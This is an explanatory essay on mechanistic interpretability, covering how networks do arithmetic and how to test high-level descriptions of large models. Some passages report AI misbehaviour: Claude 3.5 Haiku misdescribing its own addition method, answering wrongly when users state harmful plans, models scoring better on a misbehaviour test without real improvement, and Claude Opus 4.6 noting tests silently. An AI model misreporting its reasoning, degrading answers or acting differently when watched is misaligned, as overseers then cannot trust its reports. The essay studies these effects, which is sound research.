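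### How GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did

Reid and Vempala gave the same kinds of question to three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about the same, and both scored higher than GPT-3.5 at every level. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students except at level 5, where the students did better. On average the models beat the undergraduates at levels 3, 4 and 5.

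Students were better at working through an example than at writing the program, but the models wrote nearly perfect programs and made more mistakes in working through examples. If running an algorithm were the first step towards understanding it, we would expect the models to show the same pattern as the students. Reid and Vempala suggest that the models had seen programs for these well-known algorithms many times in training.

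One task was to find a network on which the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm would use exactly six routes before stopping. An easy answer is to put six points between the start and the end, each connected to both. Of nine students, six gave this answer and the other three didn't try. The six probably didn't run the algorithm in their heads, because anyone who pictures six separate routes can see that it will use each one once. None of the models' networks needed six routes. The models also tried to disprove some true statements. GPT-3.5 tested the rule about three numbers on 8, 12 and 6 and got 2 both ways, but still concluded that the rule was false.

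Reid and Vempala consider the objection that the models were only reproducing patterns from their training text. They reply that the calculation questions used random numbers, so the models had almost certainly never seen those exact questions, and that students have also seen the standard facts before. They conclude that GPT-4 had a working but not fully reliable understanding of both algorithms.

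These scores are too old to be much of a guide to current models. In September 2026 an OpenAI system found a faster way to multiply, which is harder than anything the scale tests, since even its hardest questions are about changes to an algorithm that someone already knows. But even if a system got full marks at all five levels, an examiner who saw only its answers would have to guess how it produced them, just as someone watching Skemp walk through the town has to guess at the map in his head.

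## What has been found inside networks that learned arithmetic

Researchers who have a neural network's weights can study its method by looking inside it, instead of guessing from its answers. Arithmetic is a good subject for this because researchers already know which function the network should compute, but the algorithm it uses comes from training.

### Adding on a clock face

A shift that starts at 9 o'clock and lasts five hours ends at 2 o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition, where you add as usual but start again at 1 after reaching 12.

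Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add hours on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of hours and tested it on the rest. For a long time it got the training pairs right and did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, so it couldn't just have memorised the training answers.

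Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

| Hour | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |

Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

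cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Passing 12 requires no separate step, because 420 degrees (270 + 150) is a full turn plus 60.

To choose an hour, the network then gives each one a score, which is the cosine of the difference between that hour's angle and 60 degrees. The score for 2 o'clock is 1, the highest possible, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both get 0.87, so the margin is small. Using several clocks with the hours in different orders widens the margin. On a second clock, where each hour is 150 degrees after the last, 2 o'clock still scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from both clocks are added, 2 o'clock gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and no other hour gets more than 1. The 113-hour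 network uses five clocks.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. If it is right, the weights that produce the final scores should consist of cosines and sines for the five clocks, and they do, with a remainder of under 0.55%. Of the 512 units in the layer before, 433 respond almost entirely to a single clock. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 433 units with trigonometric formulas, accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five clocks from the scores made the network worse, but removing everything except the five clocks reduced its errors.

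The description "it adds on a 113-hour clock" already predicts nearly every answer, so knowing the mechanism adds little to those predictions. It does help with counterfactual questions, such as which kinds of damage will matter. It also revealed that the five clocks developed steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while the network's performance on new pairs hardly changed. Someone who only ran the network would have thought it was learning nothing. Even so, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when performance on new pairs would suddenly improve. Their formulas also don't account for about 5% of the variation in the scores, and 79 of the 512 units don't fit the pattern well.

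### The pizza method

Other networks learn the same sums by a different method. The clock method has to multiply the cosines and sines of the two numbers together. A transformer can do this with attention, which combines information from different positions in the input in proportions that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some networks with ordinary attention and others with attention that always combined the positions equally. A typical network of each kind learned to add perfectly on a 59-hour clock, but the one with fixed attention used the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

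On a 12-hour clock, these pairs all add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the halfway point from the centre | Distance from the centre (the rim is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 7 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 7 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | none | 0 |
| 11 and 3 | 1 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 12 and 2 | 1 o'clock | 0.87 |

All the halfway points lie on the line from 7 o'clock to 1 o'clock. The halfway points for pairs that add up to 3 lie on a slightly different line, and every other total has its own line too. So the network only has to find the line closest to the point. The areas around the lines look like thin slices of pizza, which gives the method its name.

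The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The point halfway between 10 and 4 is the centre, where all the slices meet. So is the point halfway between 9 and 3, although the two pairs have different sums. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but it has pairs that are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues cut the pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and for certain differences between the two numbers it fell to zero. The accuracy of the clock network, cut down in the same way, didn't depend on the difference. The complete pizza network avoids these mistakes by using several circles, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are close together on another.

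So the two networks give the same answers while intact but fail on different sums when damaged. Someone can predict these failures by knowing the algorithm, but not by running the undamaged networks.

Zhong and colleagues found that networks in which attention plays a larger part tend to use the clock, and that some networks seem to combine both methods. Many use neither. Only 34% of their successful one-layer networks represented the numbers on circles, as did about 6% to 12% of deeper ones. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Part of the disagreement may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict definition of a circle, which excludes rough ones. But they also found networks that arranged the numbers along a line, which they left for later study. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion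 Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a quite different system that uses the same trigonometric identities, an image generator that takes pictures of numbers and produces a picture of their sum.

Whether clock and pizza count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes, as it does for long multiplication and the halving-and-doubling method. Both place the numbers on circles, combine the two points, and score each possible answer by its angle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a description general enough to cover the different circuits that earlier researchers found.

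### Why the middle digits are hard to learn

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that small transformers fail to learn the middle digits of a product such as 7,342 × 8,619 = 63,280,698. There is no known easy shortcut for calculating these digits.

A two-layer transformer was trained on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers and had to give each answer without any written working. It got fewer than 1% of the products completely right, though about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A twelve-layer network did no better. The smaller network soon learned the first digit and the last two, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds.

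Another network with the same two-layer design got every test product right. Its training examples at first included written working, which the researchers removed in stages until only the question and the answer remained. So two layers are enough for this task, and the first network failed because ordinary training didn't find a solution.

Bai and colleagues looked at how the successful network gets each digit. For the hundreds digit of our example, it needs three products and a carry:

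3 × 9 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 6 + 3 = 46

The hundreds digit is 6, and 4 carries over to the thousands column. In the first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits, such as the 3 and the 9, and stores a blend of each pair at some position in the text. In the second layer, when the network is about to output the hundreds digit, attention retrieves the blends needed for that digit from those positions. A diagram of these links looks like a tree, with the digits at the tips of the branches.

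The researchers could also use a simple formula to read the column total, here 46, from the successful network's activity. This worked much less well in the network that failed. They therefore trained a third network without written working, but with an extra training signal that rewarded it for representing each column's total. This network reached 99% accuracy, and its attention formed a similar tree.

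The diagnosis led to a working repair, which is good evidence for it. But giving a network the intermediate results might help regardless of what the original problem was. The evidence for the tree itself comes mostly from observing where attention goes, and Bai and colleagues describe their analysis as partial.

They argue that the network fails because each middle digit depends on many digits far away in the text, and ordinary training doesn't find these long-range connections. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the difficulty depends heavily on how the problem is laid out. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) put a space between the digits and used a larger network, a million examples and no extra training signal. The network got 1% of the products right without the spaces, while three networks trained with them got 89%, 80% and 78%. The spaces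 may help by giving the network somewhere to prepare the next digit, but Satariyan and colleagues haven't yet tested this against other explanations.

They found that the network represents the carry as an angle on a ring at the space before each digit. To check this, they took multiplications in which 10 carries into the thousands column and replaced the network's state at that one space with its state from another multiplication. In the other multiplication the carry was 5, and the digit products in the column nearly always had the same total as in the original. In up to 84% of cases, the network then gave the digit that a carry of 5 would produce, so they could predict which wrong digit the replacement would cause.

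The dial also helps explain the network's own mistakes. In our example, the carry into the thousands column is 4 and the digit is 0. If the dial were slightly off and the network used a carry of 5, the digit would be 1. Nearly all the remaining wrong digits in the middle of the answer were off by one, although a small error in how the network represents the digit itself would have the same effect.

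Satariyan and colleagues didn't find out how the network computes the carry. For some other columns, the same swap changed the digit only sometimes. The test also can't rule out that the dial represents the column's total with the carry included.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that long-range connections aren't part of multiplication. In the school method, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits. Wei wrote the numbers in binary and put the product of every pair of digits in a grid, so that the network could add up the columns and carry by looking only at neighbouring squares. A network with 321 parameters learned to do this from numbers of up to six binary digits, and then got every test right with numbers of up to 4,096 digits.

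This is a good reason to blame the layout and not multiplication. But Wei's grid contains all the digit products before the network starts, and the training examples show the correct next state of the grid at each step, so the network only has to learn to add up and carry. Wei understands the network's algorithm because Wei chose it first, much as programmers understand a program they wrote.

### A bag of heuristics

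Unlike the networks described so far, which learned only arithmetic, a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, which has eight billion parameters and takes in each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits.

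A small set of components accounts for 96% of the model's performance on questions it answers correctly. In the later layers, about 1.5% of the units are enough. Many of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One unit is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single unit does the subtraction; the model outputs an answer such as 158 because many units each raise its score a little.

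These rules resemble the checks on the last digit and size of 47 × 36, but the model combines them to get its answer instead of using them to catch mistakes. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, meaning a loose collection of rules of thumb. They could match 91% of the most important units to rules they had defined. They could also predict from a question alone which units would matter for it. Turning those units off reduced accuracy much more than turning off the same number of units whose rules didn't fit the question. Turning off all the units for one type of rule had a smaller effect, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. Accuracy on the matching questions fell by 29 percentage points on average,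 from about 95%.

The account is much less useful for explaining errors. The questions the model got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, so a lack of applicable rules doesn't explain the errors. Together, though, these units raised the score of the correct answer slightly less. This gives a reason for the errors, but it can't be used to identify the difficult questions without first running the model on them. Researchers have done better with a network that only adds. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes how working out the network's algorithm revealed a rare kind of sum that it handles badly, and the cause. Tests on random sums could easily have missed this.

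Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a quite different account of language models. They found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and propose that the models add with the clock method. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a unit that responds to answers ending in 8 also responds to one position on a ten-hour clock. Nikankin and colleagues think such repeating patterns are only part of the mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

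### How a language model added 36 and 59

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a second network that imitates the model but has parts that are easier to interpret, which they call features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and what they found.

The model adds 36 and 59 along three main paths that run side by side. Two of them estimate the size of the answer, one more precisely than the other. One step in these estimates combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gives "near 92". The third path handles only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 produces "ends in 5". Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

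Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the correct method people learn at school, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. They point out that the model learned to give explanations by imitating the ones in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

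The answers alone might not show which account is right. If the model answered 85, it could have failed to carry the 1, or its estimate could have been too low. Looking inside the model helps, because in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the last digits, the model's estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact.

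Not every test went as neatly. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. They warn readers not to take such numerical coincidences too seriously.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't contain any sums. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone could test the model on thousands of sums without learning that it uses the same mechanism to predict the dates in citations.

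These accounts leave out much more than Nanda and colleagues' account of their small network does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what happens. The method also doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far less capable than current models, which may add differently.

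### What "it adds" explains when the method is a patchwork

If a network uses the clock method, "it adds" sums up a single mechanism. But no single part of a bag of heuristics does the addition, so a critic could say that "it adds" then describes only the model's answers, not how the model gets them.

The many separate rules favour the same number because each reflects a true fact about the sum. For example, 36 + 59 ends in 5 and is a little over 90. Training strengthened whatever made correct answers more likely. The rules agree on 95 because 95 is the sum, just as the domino never falls because 641 is prime. Someone could list every unit and every weight without noticing that the rules all reflect facts about the same sum.

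Still, "it adds" explains less about a language model than about a calculator. By Woodward's condition, once we fix the correct answer, nothing else about the question should affect the model's output. The correct answer to both 226 − 68 and 227 − 69 is 158, but the model applies different rules to them because 226 is even and 227 is odd. It could get one right and the other wrong, so the condition holds only approximately. We also can't tell from "it adds" how far the ability extends. People who know the school method can add thirty-digit numbers by repeating the same steps, but a model's rules for numbers up to 1,000 may not work for larger ones.

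A description between the two extremes is often more useful. "The network estimates the size of the answer and works out the last digit separately" is short enough to remember, describes part of the method, and helps predict some mistakes. If the estimate for 36 + 59 falls from 92 to below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85 instead of 95, so some wrong answers should be off by exactly ten.

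## How to test a high-level description of a large network

Researchers can check the description "it adds" against arithmetic, because the correct answer to 36 + 59 is known. Most of what a large language model does has no agreed answer to check against. To test the claim that a model is honest, or that one part of it detects danger, we need another method. A model that large may also have no true high-level descriptions.

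### Behaviour, mechanism and training

An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how much high-level descriptions of a large network can differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set where each had two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence to each question in which the user announced a plan to use the answer to do harm, the model got only 48.1% right.

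"The model often gives wrong answers to people who announce harmful plans" describes the model's behaviour, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. The researchers also describe the mechanism, in which features that detect harm interact with a refusal feature and together reduce attention to the correct answer. A description of training would explain how this mechanism arose. Perhaps it is a side effect of examples in which the model had to refuse dangerous requests, but the descriptions of the behaviour and the mechanism could be correct even if this guess is wrong.

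A description of a model's behaviour can be as short as four numbers. Anthropic had earlier found more than 3,000 values in 700,000 of Claude's conversations. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) reduces such lists to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour, and uses 300,000 conversations to place each model on them. Four numbers are easy to remember and compare, but they are averages, so they hide how a model's behaviour varies between conversations. A model in the middle of the warmth scale might be moderately warm with everyone, or very warm when discussing friendships and cold when discussing tax returns.

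### What makes an explanation faithful

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the mechanisms inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A network that can handle new cases must have learned regularities in its training data, and learning them leaves structure inside the network. That structure is the reason for the network's outputs, so an ideal account of it would explain them.

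They define an explanation in mechanistic interpretability as one that is about the model itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, traces the steps from cause to effect, and is falsifiable. An account that merely satisfies its readers doesn't refer to real things inside the model, and it may not be falsifiable.

They then define an explanation as faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that the value it predicts for each layer of the network is close to the actual value. For example, a machine that finds 47 × 36 by long multiplication produces 282 and 1410 along the way. An explanation based on halving and doubling predicts 72, 144 and 288 instead, so it isn't faithful, even though it gives the right answer to every multiplication.

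A complete copy of a network is perfectly faithful by this definition, but having the copy wouldn't help anyone understand the network. So an explanation also has to be short or simple enough to use, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations should compress. The definition also can't be used to judge the description "the output is the product", which is true of a calculator but predicts no intermediate values. It tests descriptions of the algorithm, the middle one of Marr's levels.

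The argument gives a good reason to think there is something inside a network to find. It doesn't show that people could understand it, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt for networks with broad abilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the claim that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They present it as a conjecture that their field needs.

### Predicting new cases

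A correct description of one part of a network should help us predict when that part will be active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) applied this test to an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on single units of the model, called neurons, and wrote a short description of each.

Another language model then read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, it estimated the neuron's activity word by word. Switching a neuron off made the Qwen model's predictions worse, and substituting the estimated activity undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo. The descriptions also helped in writing new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of about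 ten billion words and word fragments.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. For example, one of the neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to text about tornadoes. A judge told only about Colorado would still do very well, since few random passages mention either. The word-by-word test is harder because the judge also has to predict how strong the activity is.

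The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for harder test cases, including gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by just reading the prompt.

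Descriptions of a model's character often fail on new cases. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that older Claude models trained on situations much like those in a test of misbehaviour did better on that test, but no better on separate audits. Someone who saw only the test scores would have concluded that the models had become better behaved. Other kinds of training, such as stories about AIs behaving admirably and conversations in which Claude advised someone with an ethical problem, did carry over to very different situations.

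In December 2026 Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A description such as "the model is honest" may therefore be true in the settings where people have tested it and false elsewhere. We can still use such a description if we know its limits, as we do for a car's differential, but descriptions of a model's character rarely include them.

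### Changing a part

A neuron might be active in every French text without affecting the output. We would then learn little about how the model works by correctly predicting the neuron's activity, so researchers also change parts of the network and check how the output changes.

In the experiment with harmful plans, the description of the mechanism implies that suppressing the refusal feature should restore the right answers. When the researchers suppressed only that feature, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They also tested other explanations, such as the possibility that the model represents the wrong answer as true in a harmful context.

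This is good evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence for the rest of the account. Suppressing refusal might make the model more likely to answer through several mechanisms at once, and perhaps only one of them involves attention. A description passes a stricter test if it predicts exactly what will change. The researchers who swapped one carry for another in a network that multiplies could predict which wrong digit would usually come out, and few other accounts of that network would have predicted that digit.

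### Shortening a proof

Suppose we want to be certain that a machine multiplies four-digit numbers correctly. There are 9,000 such numbers, so we could run it on all 81 million pairs. But if we know it uses long multiplication, we need to check much less.

To multiply a number by a single digit, the machine repeatedly multiplies two digits and adds a carry, which is never more than 8 (because 9 × 9 + 8 = 89). That gives 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 cases. To add up the rows two at a time, it adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If the machine passes these 1,100 checks, uses the same parts for every column and lines up the rows properly, the distributive law guarantees that it multiplies all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers correctly, and pairs of thirty-digit numbers too if it has room for them.

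We could shorten the proof only because we had correctly described how the machine works. If it used halving and doubling instead, the 1,100 checks would prove nothing about its answers. We can therefore test an explanation by the length of the proof it allows.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can check them all, but slowly. The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Someone who knows this can focus on the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and check whether the larger number in each pair gets enough extra attention for the network to output it.

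"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Each proof guarantees that a network gets at least a certain percentage of inputs right. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave a higher guaranteed percentage.

The main obstacle was noise. A trained network never follows its algorithm exactly, and a short proof can't treat every small deviation separately, so it has to assume the worst case. Suppose there are a hundred independent deviations of 0.1, each equally likely to push the result up or down. They will mostly cancel out, leaving a total of about 1, but the proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which makes 10. In a large network the deviations accumulate from layer to layer, and the guarantee soon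 becomes too weak to be useful.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to networks that use the pizza method for clock arithmetic. Researchers had not been able to explain one layer of these networks, so they could prove things about it only by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that the layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. This gave them a much quicker way to prove an upper bound on the layer's error.

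All these networks are tiny, and their tasks have exact right answers. A proof about a language model would first need a precise statement of what the model should do, and nobody has one for a task like giving helpful advice.

### When several accounts fit

Competing descriptions of the same network can each pass all these tests. For example, a network with two neurons can control a staircase light that has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. The first neuron counts the switches that are up. The second subtracts 1 from that count and replaces a negative result with 0. The network's output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, and the light is on if the output is more than ½.

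| Switches up | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | off |

One person says that the network uses logic. The first neuron detects whether at least one switch is up, the second detects whether both are, and the light comes on if at least one is up but not both. Another person says that the network does binary addition. The first neuron holds the total and the second holds the carry. The output is the last digit of the sum, which is 0 when both switches are up because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary.

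Setting the neurons to combinations that never occur naturally, such as 2 and 0, doesn't help us decide between the two accounts, because both correctly predict whether the light comes on for all six possible combinations. A third account is that the network checks for "top up, bottom down" and "top down, bottom up" separately. We can reject it because the neurons have the same values in both cases, so nothing after them could respond differently to the two.

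By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, the binary account is slightly better than the logical one because it also predicts that the first neuron will be at 2 rather than 1 when both switches are up. The two accounts are equally good for someone who only wants to know about the light.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained small networks on simple logical functions like this one, so that they could list every candidate explanation, and tried the two main strategies researchers use. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and work out what it does. The second is to start with a possible algorithm and look for places in the network that behave like its steps when changed.

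Both strategies led to multiple answers. Many different circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm matched the network, and the same algorithm could match it in different places. Researchers who stopped at the first explanation that passed would have had no reason to suspect that the others existed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has only one ideal explanation of the kind they describe. Méloux and colleagues' results don't refute this, because the tests may have been too weak to identify that explanation. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether we need a unique explanation. An explanation that predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it may be enough for many purposes. But two explanations that agree on every case so far may disagree on the next one, so a hospital or a bank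 would have good reason to care which is right.

Proofs can sometimes decide between rival descriptions of a network. A deck of five cards has 120 possible shuffles, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Researchers had trained networks to identify that single shuffle, and two groups had published different accounts of how the networks do it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, couldn't turn either account into a useful guarantee of accuracy. They found further structure that both groups had missed. Using their own account, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in a third of the time it takes to check every pair of shuffles. The other networks lacked such a guarantee, so this account may also be incomplete.

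### Whether single neurons have one job

High-level descriptions of a large model would be much easier to find if each neuron had one recognisable function. For several years most researchers thought this was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it has to represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

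In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Much of what looked like a jumble turned out to be gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

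As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Someone determined to connect two things usually can, and "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated until we know how the neuron developed. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. But that project used a different model, weaker tools and a different standard, so the two percentages can't be compared directly to measure progress.

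Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for two questions on unrelated subjects, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

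In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) accepts that a large model uses a small share of its neurons at a time, but points out that a small share can be a very large number. The reply measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions from getting more than 2.9% worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

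If each of those neurons had a clear ten-word description, the descriptions for a single word of output would run to nearly three million words, about five copies of *War and Peace*. A reader could skip the many neurons that probably make only tiny adjustments, but this is still the difficulty that Søgaard found with long lists of simple rules. The neuron findings help anyone who wants to know what one part of a model does, but to describe what the whole model does, someone still has to group the parts into something much shorter.

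### From the top down or from the bottom up

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should start with the large patterns. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large network to other complex systems, such as the weather or a human mind. Meteorologists don't follow individual air molecules, and psychologists don't explain a person's decisions one brain cell at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They add that years of work on mechanisms have produced few practical results.

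They recommend a top-down method called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. To study honesty, for example, researchers give a model many honest and dishonest statements and look for a pattern across thousands of neurons that differs between the two kinds of statement. Without knowing what each neuron contributes, they can then measure that pattern in new conversations, or strengthen it and see whether the model becomes more honest.

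Meteorologists can ignore molecules because physicists have worked out how temperature and pressure depend on them, and therefore when those quantities can be trusted. Nobody has done this for a pattern labelled "honesty" in a large network. The pattern might instead track whether a statement sounds confident, in which case strengthening it would make the model more convincing but no more honest. Testing it on confident lies would help, but someone has to think of the confidence explanation first.

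Researchers who study mechanisms can reply that looking only at the whole can mislead us about what a model knows. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous information about computer security. The models scored worse on questions about it after the training, but when Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after, they found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a strong argument against relying on behaviour alone, but a weaker one against Hendrycks and Hiscott, because they also look inside the model. A pattern across many neurons might also have revealed the hidden knowledge.

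Cammarata's essay offers a more direct reply. If people gave up on single neurons because they misread a few examples, the lack of results so far is a poor guide to what is possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't expect to understand a network by listing its neurons either. They agree that understanding every part isn't enough to understand the system, and they want to find the variables that matter in its calculations, which are usually larger patterns. So the two sides disagree more about where to start looking for a good description than about what it would look like.

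Some newer methods don't fit clearly on either side. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words, and another to rebuild the state from that description. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must contain a lot of information about the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the two copies could in principle pass information through odd word choices, and the plain meaning of the text could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

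Two of the best-known groups that study mechanisms have also become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, was now also describing models at other levels of abstraction.

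Hendrycks and Hiscott could take this as a sign that they were right, but Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now, and newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. For these reasons, a team might put off a complete account of the mechanism even if it expected to find one eventually.
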